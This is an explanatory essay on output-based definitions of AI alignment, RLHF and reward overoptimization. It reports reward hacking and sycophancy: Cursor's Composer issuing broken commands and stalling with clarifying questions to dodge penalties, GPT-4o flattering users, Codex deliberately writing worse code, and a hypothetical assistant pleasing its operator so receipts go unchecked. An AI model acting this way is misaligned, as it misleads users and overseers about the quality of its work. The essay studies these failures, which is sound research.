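# Self-certifying alignment: when the definition of alignment is also the training objective

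## Defining alignment by outputs and training for approval

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want of them. Researchers don't agree on what "alignment" means, and *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares the word to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that people can rally around because nobody has fixed its meaning. Some researchers call a system aligned if whoever checks its outputs finds them acceptable often enough. Others call it aligned if it is trying to do what the person it works for wants. The choice matters because developers train most chatbots to produce outputs that people, or programs imitating people's judgments, rate highly. If "aligned" means that raters accept the outputs, a developer whose training succeeds has an aligned model by definition. Such a definition is self-certifying, because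 it certifies the model by the same standard the developer trained it to meet.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, shows how this can happen. The update's training included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tested the update on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it, judging by several measures that included the same kind of clicks. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions.

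Oddly, the clicks were used both to train the model and to judge it. A thumbs-up is ordinarily decent evidence that an answer was useful. But once a model has been trained toward whatever earns a thumbs-up, a high share of them mostly confirms that the training worked. The share could rise because the model had become more useful or because it had become more agreeable. OpenAI had other training signals and tests, so user approval was never the whole standard, but it was enough to tip the decision.

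The training objective and the measure of success are more closely linked in Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make suggestions only above that threshold. The company trained the model for acceptance and also used acceptance as its headline result, reporting that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an accept rate 28% higher than before.

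### The output-based definition

The idea behind such judgments can be put exactly. A system *S* is aligned relative to an evaluator *E*, an input distribution *D* and a threshold *t* if *E* accepts *S*'s outputs on *D* at a rate of at least *t*:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\,E(x, S(x)) = 1\,\right] \ge t$$

The left-hand side is the acceptance rate. *E* may be a user, a paid rater, another AI model or a set of software tests. *D* specifies which situations count and how often each occurs. Changing any of the three parameters can change whether the same system counts as aligned. The definition does not consider how *S* arrived at its outputs.

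OpenAI publishes a measure that fits this pattern almost exactly. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of how well models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *D* is a set of 596 short conversations, each written to test a particular clause. *E* is an OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, which reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, then scores the response from 1 to 7. It scores each response five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the grader, had the highest compliance rate at 89%.

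Guo and Wolfe set no threshold, and they advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often they arise in real use. But they attribute the rise across generations partly to "genuine alignment improvements", which turns a result about acceptance rates into a claim about alignment. An online review of the documentation for a later OpenAI model, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects to the same kind of step, arguing that a developer who means that a model did better on the evaluations should say that.

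*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement as a minimum standard, though not as a definition of alignment. It argues that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own published rules when the company's own model is the judge. Anthropic's models did so 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The study also found that the judges were sometimes too strict. For example, one OpenAI rule on imminent danger calls for disclaimers and generic safety advice, and the judges marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the emergency called for it.

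The closest formal counterpart is in *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025), which defines an agent as sufficiently aligned if a sufficient proportion of its behavior, over a wide enough range of foreseeable contexts, is consistent with some standard. The proportion corresponds to *t* and the range of contexts to *D*. But Baum's definition uses a standard instead of an evaluator, and an agent can break a standard without anyone noticing. Baum's notion of outcome alignment does include an evaluator, since it means producing a result that the relevant party judges to be a permissible solution. In Baum's example, Peter asks an AI assistant to book a table for a wedding anniversary and receives emails confirming the booking. The outcome is what Peter wanted, though the assistant may have bribed the staff or threatened the manager to get it. Baum treats how the assistant got the table as a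 separate matter, called execution alignment.

Earlier texts tend to define alignment by both outputs and intentions. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, define an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Much of their explanation of these terms concerns outputs, such as giving accurate information and not being offensive. But they also want the AI to make "a clear attempt" at the task, and they hold that it is not honest if it merely imitates the responses expected of a humble and honest expert. An evaluator who sees only the responses may be unable to tell this imitation from actual honesty.

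Anthropic researchers adopted the same three criteria as a "pragmatic" definition of alignment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In the same paper, they worried that their techniques might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that come out in subtler contexts. That worry makes sense only if alignment requires more than having a model's outputs accepted on the inputs already tested.

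The mixture is clearest in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex. The paper defines a model as "intent misaligned" if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when B. This definition starts from an output the user would not have chosen, but the two capability conditions rule out simple inability, so what remains looks more like a fault of intent. Codex came close to meeting the definition. When its prompt contained subtle bugs, it wrote worse code than it was able to write, and the gap grew with model size.

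The instructions to raters usually determine who *E* is and what *E* has in mind. Kirk and colleagues sort datasets by whether the designers defined their terms in detail or left raters to interpret them. Google's LaMDA chatbot project defined safety in detail. Anthropic's researchers mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so the meanings depended on that particular group of workers.

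### Why outputs, and what Christiano's definition asks instead

There are good reasons to look at outputs. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) gives one, analyzing alignment in economic terms as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. People usually describe alignment in terms of goals, but the agent's actions are what ultimately matter to the principal. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) add the practical reason that outsiders can examine outputs even when a company keeps its model's internals closed. They also warn that a development process may be "doomed to success" if it relies on one kind of method both to align a model and to look for misalignment.

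Intentions are hard to measure. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) aim for a model that acts in accordance with the user's intentions, but their main metric is how much paid raters, called labelers, prefer its outputs. They acknowledge that the labelers did not write the prompts and may misjudge what the user wanted. They also acknowledge that measuring honesty would require comparing the model's statements with its beliefs. Since they could not read its beliefs, they measured whether the statements were true.

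Paul Christiano, a co-author of that work and one of the originators of its training method, had proposed a motive-based definition in 2018. Under this definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano explicitly separates alignment from knowledge and ability, so better information could improve an assistant without making it more aligned. For example, an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is still aligned if the operator actually prefers oranges, because it was trying to do what the operator wanted.

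An output test classifies such cases differently. The well-meaning assistant fails because the operator rejects the apples. An assistant that brings oranges only so that a contented operator will stop checking the receipts would pass, even though it is misaligned by Christiano's definition.

Christiano concedes that the definition is imprecise, in part because it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximize it. By the same reasoning, training a model for approval does not establish that the model seeks approval.

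### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs which earn a high reward become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by about 40 contractors, and then took three more steps.

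1. **Collect ratings.** Labelers saw between four and nine outputs for the same prompt and ranked them. The prompts for this stage numbered about 33,000.
2. **Fit a reward model.** A second model learned to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*). The difference between two responses' scores gives the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first, through the logistic function σ: a tie means 50%, and a lead of one point about 73%. Training minimizes −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*ᵥᵥ) − *r*(*x*, *y*ₗ)), where *y*ᵥᵥ is the response that the labeler preferred and *y*ₗ the other one.
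3. **Optimize the model against it.** InstructGPT then answered about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring each answer, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to raise the scores. The reward also included a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had imitated the contractors, to limit how far training could exploit errors in the reward model.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the human labelers. When tested on labelers whose rankings it had not seen, it predicted their preferences 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

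Labelers also did the main evaluation. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues took the test prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the original 40 labelers. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text. Training for approval can therefore improve more than approval. However, the second group of labelers were still people reading outputs and saying which they liked, so they would share any weakness common to such readers.

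### True quality, approval and reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to track what RLHF improves. True quality, R*, is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. Human approval, R-human, is the judgment of actual people, who have limited time and attention. The training reward, R-train, is the automatic score that stands in for their judgment during training, usually from a reward model.

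One of their experiments used programming problems. R* was whether a program passed every test in a thorough suite, which averaged 34 tests per problem. R-human was the verdict of a student with programming experience who had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. Wen and colleagues noticed that the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so they used the two simplest tests in the suite for R-train. This crude reward correlated fairly well with the students' verdicts, at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. The correlation between true correctness and the students' verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

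Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure that tracks a goal well tends to track it less well once someone optimizes for the measure. If this holds for RLHF, approval will become a poorer guide to quality as training optimizes harder for approval.

A gap between R-train and R-human is relatively easy to recognize as a fault. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two such gaps in Composer, Cursor's coding model, which the company retrains on rewards derived from users' responses. The training process originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not punish it for code it had not written. The engineers treated both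 habits as defects and changed the reward. They could do so because they could compare the reward with what users wanted from the tool.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that a higher score means a better model "by definition", provided that the reward measures what users really want. Suppose that the reward captures users' approval perfectly, so that R-train always matches R-human, and that "aligned" means only that users approve. Comparing the two, which exposed Composer's habits, would then show no difference. R-human would be both the training target and the definition of alignment, so it is unclear what could count as failure. A model might gain approval by being more useful, by flattering people or by making its mistakes harder to find, and the acceptance rate would rise in the same way in each case.

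## The argument that a model trained for approval is aligned by definition

Combining an output-based definition with training for approval gives a short argument:

1. A system is aligned if the evaluator accepts its outputs at or above some threshold rate.
2. Training adjusts the system so that this same evaluator accepts its outputs more often.
3. The training succeeds, and the acceptance rate reaches the threshold.
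4. Therefore the trained system is aligned.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 2 explains why the acceptance rate is high. A high rate would be a discovery if engineers had trained the model only to write correct programs, but if they trained it to please the same reviewers who judge it, only a failure of training could have prevented that result.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is a definition, and the main objection to it is that it leaves out what people wanted from an aligned system. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims, true of some training runs and false of others.

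### Whether acceptance makes an output good

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. According to Miller, in *Euthyphro Dilemma*, Socrates' own arguments clearly favor the first view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that Socrates and Euthyphro both hold that an act is pious exactly when the gods love it. They disagree about which of these facts explains the other.

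The same question applies to Premise 1. Suppose that raters accept all the good answers and no others. They might accept the answers because they are good, or the answers might count as good because raters accept them. The acceptance rate would be the same either way, but the difference matters once a model is trained for acceptance. If acceptance makes an answer good, any training that raises acceptance improves the answers, but if acceptance only indicates that an answer is good, training might raise acceptance without improving the answers.

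Philosophers discuss this as response-dependence, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989 for concepts like red, which seem to depend on how people respond to things. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives a general form for such accounts, identifying an attribute with a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. An output-based definition has nearly the same form. The response is acceptance, the beings are the evaluators, and the conditions include the inputs and whatever time and information the evaluators have.

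Crispin Wright starts from the conditional that if the conditions for judging are good, then a thing has some quality exactly when a suitable observer judges that it does. This could be true because the judgments determine which things have the quality or because they reliably track it. Wright calls the question of which explanation is right one of the "order of determination," and proposes four requirements for concluding that the judgments determine the quality. First, people who understand the concept must be able to know the conditional just by thinking about it. Second, the description of good conditions must have real content, such as daylight and normal eyesight, and can't amount to "whatever it takes to judge correctly." Third, that description must not presuppose that the thing already has the quality. Fourth, there must be no other explanation for why the first three requirements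 hold.

Wright argues that color meets all four and that shape does not. Someone who looks carefully at a square tile will usually judge it to be square, but a square is a figure with four equal sides and four right angles, and measuring the tile can show that the judgment was wrong. People know from experience that looking and measuring generally agree, since the concept of a square doesn't guarantee it.

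The correctness of an answer, like the shape of an object, does not depend on anyone's judgment of it. The concept of a correct answer does not guarantee that a rater with ten minutes will accept all and only the correct ones. One could stipulate a rater who has whatever it takes to spot every mistake, but then the rater's verdicts would match the correct answers only by stipulation. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, shows that the same kind of stipulation would make even squareness look response-dependent. Giving the rater an answer key doesn't help either, because something other than the rater's verdict must already have settled which answers belong in the key.

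Wright's account also has to deal with a chameleon that is red in the dark but turns green when someone switches on a light to look at it. To handle such cases, Wright restricts the conditional to the color the chameleon has while the conditions for judging hold. An output-based definition is similarly limited to the outputs a model produces under the specified conditions, and it implies nothing about how the model behaves when nobody is checking.

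### A joke, a tone, a program and medical advice

People ask AI models for many kinds of things, and the order of determination isn't the same for all of them.

If a user asks for a joke and finds the reply funny, it would be odd to insist that the joke was not really funny for that user. In the 3:16 AM interview *Truth, Objectivity, Meaning and Realism*, Wright calls a subject objective when the best methods of assessing statements about it force a single answer to every question. Arithmetic is objective in this sense, and matters of taste presumably are not. If a developer trains a model to amuse this user and then measures how often the user is amused, a higher score means the model has become funnier for this user. This holds only if the developer measures amusement itself. A click on a thumbs-up button is only evidence of amusement, since the user may click it to be polite.

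A preferred tone is similar. If someone likes short, blunt replies, those are the right replies for that person, and no expert can overrule the preference. But people don't always agree with themselves. Someone may enjoy a flattering reply at first and resent it the next day, and the developer then has to decide which reaction counts.

With a program, however, the user decides what it should do, such as sort a list of names, but not whether it does so. A program that crashes on an empty list will crash even if the user approved it. In the programming study by Wen and colleagues, thorough tests measured whether the programs were correct, and students gave their own verdicts. How closely the verdicts matched the test results depended on those students and programs, and could have been different.

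The gap can be even wider with medical advice. Whether two medicines are safe to take together depends on what they do in the body. The person asking usually doesn't know the answer, so they are a poor judge of the reply, and they may rate it long before any harm could appear. But some questions are still the patient's to decide, such as whether a drug's pain relief is worth the drowsiness it causes.

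Self-certification is harmless if acceptance constitutes the property people care about. If acceptance is only evidence of that property, training can raise acceptance without improving anything else, and the definition will count the rise as better alignment. The resulting harm depends on the evaluator's mistakes. A test suite that caught every bug would be safe to train against, even though passing the tests would not be what made a program correct. Wright makes a related point about pain. People may never be wrong when they judge that they are in pain, but that doesn't mean their judgments create the pain.

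A word like "helpful" covers both kinds of property. A helpful reply about two medicines has to be correct, but it should also address the user's worry in words they can follow and a tone they don't mind. A rater usually gives one verdict on all of this. Premise 1 sounds plausible for tone and relevance, where the user has considerable authority, and a developer can easily assume that it is just as plausible for facts. In training, a friendlier tone can also make up for a factual mistake, since both affect the same score.

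Askell and colleagues describe alignment, at a high level, as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. They don't settle whose ranking counts, or whether it should reflect people's preferences, their idealized preferences, their wellbeing or an ethical standard. Ranking by preference gives the user more authority than ranking by wellbeing. But even the preference reading does not support premise 1, because the preferences concern outcomes and the evaluator accepts or rejects outputs. For example, a patient who would prefer not to be poisoned can still approve advice that leads to poisoning.

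### If acceptance settled the matter everywhere

Someone might accept all this and still define alignment as acceptance, treating "aligned" as a technical term. The literature on response-dependence suggests two costs.

One problem with defining alignment as a disposition to win approval is that alignment would no longer explain approval. Johnston noticed that people ordinarily explain why a thing looks red by saying that it is red. If being red just means being disposed to look red, the explanation becomes "it is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red." A company might similarly want to say that raters accept its model's answers because the model is aligned. Under an output-based definition, that means only that raters accept the answers because they tend to accept them. Peter Menzies and Philip Pettit reply, in the case of color, that a general disposition can still explain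 a particular appearance. By the same reasoning, a model's general acceptability could explain why one answer won approval, but the explanation is thin because it leaves out whether the answer was accurate, flattering or merely confident.

Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, describes an alternative that keeps the ordinary explanation. People's responses might determine which property the word "red" refers to, while the property itself is physical, such as the way a surface reflects light. Speakers who want to refer to a common property then learn to discount distorted appearances. On a view like this, raters' approval could help to identify good answers without settling whether any particular answer is good. Flattery might be one of the distortions to discount, but Premise 1 allows no such discounting.

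The other problem arises when the judges change. Yates imagines that surgery swaps everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. If red things are the things that look red to normal people, grass will be red in the morning. Yates is willing to accept this for colors but is less sure about morality. If goodness is whatever people approve of, cruelty to animals would become good if people came to approve of it. Simon Blackburn says that in that case the cruelty would be no more permissible and the people would have become worse.

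A widely used chatbot could also change the people who judge it. If it gradually accustomed its users to flattery, its acceptance rate would rise because the users had changed, and it would count as better aligned under a definition in terms of "the user". The standard remedy in philosophy is to tie the definition to people as they actually are, so that later changes in their dispositions make no difference. For an AI model, that would mean judging it by the standards users had before they used it. But some changes in people's standards are improvements, and a fixed definition would exclude those too. Peter Railton objects to fixing moral values like this because what is good for one population may not be good for another with different dispositions.

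### Whether the trainer and the certifier are the same evaluator

Premise 2 requires the evaluator in training to be the one in the definition. In practice, the two can differ in several ways.

| | In training | When certifying the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Usually a reward model | People, or a different grader |
| Whose request it is | Often a stranger's, as interpreted by a paid rater | The user's own |
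| What the judge decides | Which of several outputs is better | Whether an output is good enough |
| Time and information | A few minutes with the text of the answer | Possibly weeks of using the answer |
| Inputs | Prompts that the developer collected | Whatever people ask later |

A reward model trained on comparisons learns that one answer is better than another, even when both are useless. The timing of the verdict also matters, because a programmer who has relied on code for a month knows things about it that a rater had no chance to learn. If the programmer's verdict counts for certification, the model can fail in ways that its training never penalized.

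Even if the same person rated the outputs and later certified the model, training might not optimize for what that person wants. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, says one cause is that people's choices mix means with ends. Shown two clips of a robot that has not yet reached a treasure, people prefer the one in which it moves toward the treasure. A standard reward model trained on such choices can treat being near the treasure as valuable in itself. Something similar happened in an early experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The trained system climbed the ladder and stayed at the top.

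Van Roy uses a toy problem to show how badly a small error of this kind can mislead training. Reaching a goal gives a large reward *M*, but the only route goes through a stepping-stone, where each step gives a reward of −1. After reaching the goal, the system has to spend a long time in a starting state that gives no reward. The best policy is to keep making the trip. Now suppose the learned reward is accurate except at the stepping-stone, where it is *M*/20. If a round trip takes about a hundred steps, traveling to the goal gives roughly *M*/100 per step under the learned reward, while staying on the stepping-stone gives *M*/20, about five times as much. Training therefore produces a system that stays on the stepping-stone forever. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

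The person whose choices trained such a system would probably reject it on sight. Premise 2 is false in this case, which is useful because the certifier can catch an error that the training evaluator rewarded.

### Whether the training succeeds

Whether training for approval succeeds depends on whose approval counts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) observes that optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score it gives. The outputs do not always improve by the standard the reward model was supposed to represent. Researchers call it overoptimization when the score keeps rising while performance by the intended standard falls.

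Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of outputs and used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

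They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the model's outputs from where they started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and took its square root, *d*. The gold score *R*, counted from a starting value of zero, then followed these formulas closely:

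$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α reflects how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, *d* = α/β, even though the proxy score is higher than ever. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

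Ordinary random error in the proxy would not produce this decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. Choosing answers with high proxy scores partly selects for positive noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings only Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) points of gold score on average. If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

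Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. Ouyang and colleagues had trained InstructGPT with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments, such a penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

A later study asks how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses and gives no information about any others. At best, therefore, the data can help a developer find the best of those 2*M* responses, and the expected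 maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly. The permitted KL divergence *K* sets another limit. The average gain Δ over the original model can't exceed the smaller of the two:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice is to let *K* grow in line with log(*pM*). Allowing more divergence than that risks overoptimization, because the data contain no information to guide the extra divergence. The data limit grows roughly with the square root of log *M*, so doubling it means raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

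Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score reached during optimization, compared with 57.1% for a linear function of *M*. Log *M* alone explained 99.0%, so the experiment is better evidence that the gains grow slowly than that they follow the square root of log *M* specifically.

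In both studies a reward model stood in for people, so the results concern the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues point out a further gap, between the labels and what people intend, which their experiments could not capture. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Because a high reward-model score is not enough, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a trained model with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Fresh human judgments can reveal a reward model's errors, but they are less useful when the new raters would make the same mistakes as the original ones.

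Developers can also reduce overoptimization by collecting new ratings during training and fitting a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing the training into *k* such rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score. Collecting new ratings also brings the training evaluator closer to the certifying one, which makes premises 2 and 3 more nearly true but has no bearing on premise 1. As developers get better at training for approval, their models therefore become more likely to meet a definition of alignment that is also the training objective.

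Success in this sense concerns only a model's outputs, so Christiano's warning against inferring a system's motives from its training objective still applies. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares the training signal to a chisel, which shapes a statue but doesn't have to resemble it.

### Degrees of self-certification

A model successfully trained for approval is aligned by construction only if training and certification use the same evaluator, under the same conditions, on the same distribution of inputs. Otherwise, alignment is a matter of degree, and a simple bound relates that degree to the differences between training and certification.

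Let *s* be the rate at which the training evaluator accepts the trained model's outputs on the training inputs. Let τ be the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs. And let δ be the share of the trained model's outputs, on the certifying inputs, about which the two evaluators disagree. Changing the inputs can lower the acceptance rate by at most τ, and changing the evaluator can lower it by at most δ. So

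$$\text{certified acceptance rate} \ge s - \tau - \delta$$

If the right-hand side is at least the threshold *t*, successful training guarantees a pass. Suppose *s* is 95% and τ and δ are 5% each. The certifier will then accept at least 85% of the outputs, so with a threshold of 80% the model was certain to pass before anyone ran the test. If δ is 20% instead, training guarantees only that the certifier will accept at least 70%. The model could then pass or fail, so the developer learns something from the test.

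A developer who estimates δ before training can't safely assume that it will stay the same. Optimization favors outputs that the training evaluator rates too highly, so the two evaluators may disagree much more about the trained model than they did about the original. This happened with the proxy and gold models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A small δ is reassuring only if the certifier is a good judge, because two evaluators who overlook the same mistakes will agree about them.

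### How a model can pass without getting better

In an invented example where premises 2 and 3 are exactly true, a model answers 100 factual questions and gets 60 right. The developer then trains it for the evaluator's approval and tests it with the same evaluator on the same questions. It still gets 60 right, but its answers are more convincing.

| | Right answers accepted, of 60 | Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | All answers accepted, of 100 |
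|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51 (85%) | 16 (40%) | 67 |
| After training | 54 (90%) | 30 (75%) | 84 |

If the threshold is 80%, the model counts as aligned after training but not before, although it gives no more correct answers. Of the 17 additional acceptances, 14 are of wrong answers. The evaluator's false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, rises from 40% to 75%. Its approval also becomes less informative, because the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 76% (51 of 67) to 64% (54 of 84). Someone who relied on accepted answers would be worse off with the model that counts as aligned.

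This can happen without anyone intending it. Before training, the evaluator accepted 16 wrong answers, and each received the same reward as a correct one. Training therefore reinforced whatever made those answers convincing. A participant in the forum dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* calls this adverse selection for outputs that look good to the rater but are bad. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. The effect is strongest when correct answers are hard to find and wrong ones are easy to make convincing.

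The model in the example reached an acceptance rate of 84% with 60 right answers. If the evaluator had still accepted 85% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the model would have needed about 98 right answers to reach that rate, and 89 to pass the threshold.

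## Sycophancy as a way to win approval

A model can win acceptance by agreeing with the person it is talking to, without improving its answers. Sycophancy means endorsing or flattering a user's view where accuracy or sound judgment calls for something else. An evaluator who believes that antibiotics cure colds, for example, may be pleased to hear that they are right and approve the answer. Agreement becomes a problem when the user's acceptance is only evidence that an answer is good, but not when the user's opinion settles the question, such as whether a joke amuses them.

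### How optimization multiplies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training for approval makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. They start with a base model, meaning the model before anyone optimizes it against a reward. Training then looks for the mix of answers with the highest average reward, minus a penalty of 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model. A larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the base model, so β measures how hard the training optimizes. The solution multiplies the base probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* by exp(β × reward), and then divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to one:

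$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the base model's answers agree with it while 70% correct it. Every agreeing answer scores one reward unit more than every correcting one, and β is 2. Training then multiplies the weight of the agreeing answers, relative to the correcting ones, by e², or about 7.39. Their weight becomes 0.3 × 7.39 ≈ 2.22, against 0.7 for the corrections, so about 76% of the trained model's answers agree with the false belief.

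If evaluators accept 90% of answers that agree with the user and 60% of answers that correct the user, a model that learns to correct the user about a third as often can raise its acceptance rate from 69% to about 83%. With a threshold of 80%, the model counts as aligned only after this training.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The change in the rate of agreement equals the covariance between agreement and the weight exp(β × reward) across the base model's answers, divided by *Z*. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. The theorem also holds for any other measurable behavior in an answer.

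A base model that rarely agrees with false beliefs is partly protected, because the change is also proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of its answers that agree. If only 1% of the answers in the example had agreed at first, the same training would have raised the share to about 7%. Stronger optimization weakens this protection, and with β = 4 the share would reach about 36%.

Average rewards can mislead because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. If all correcting answers score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 4, the agreeing answers average only 0.2. With agreement again starting at 30%, weak optimization (β = 0.5) lowers it to about 26%, but stronger optimization (β = 2) raises it to about 90%. A developer who checked for sycophancy early in training could see it falling and wrongly conclude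 that more training would be safe.

Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar effect without changing the model. Shapira and colleagues show that it increases agreement when agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the reward ranking. A larger *n* makes the very top of the ranking matter more.

### Why raters reward agreement

Optimization can only amplify a preference that the reward already contains. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They average, over all such pairs, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the average is positive, a reward model that fits the raters' preferences exactly will score agreement higher than correction on average, and optimization will increase agreement, at least when the optimization is weak. The gap of one reward unit in the example corresponds to raters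 who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time.

The reward can favor correction on average even when agreeing answers win most of the comparisons. Suppose raters compare one correction with ten agreeing answers. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons, yet their average log-odds of winning is slightly negative, so the reward favors correction on average.

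Raters might favor agreement because they share the user's belief, or because agreement feels supportive even when they don't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is the most likely to hold any mistaken belief it contains. They did not test this conjecture, but a thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

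To test how often real reward models favor agreement, researchers added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's first answer to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On the rest, correcting answers scored at least as high on average.

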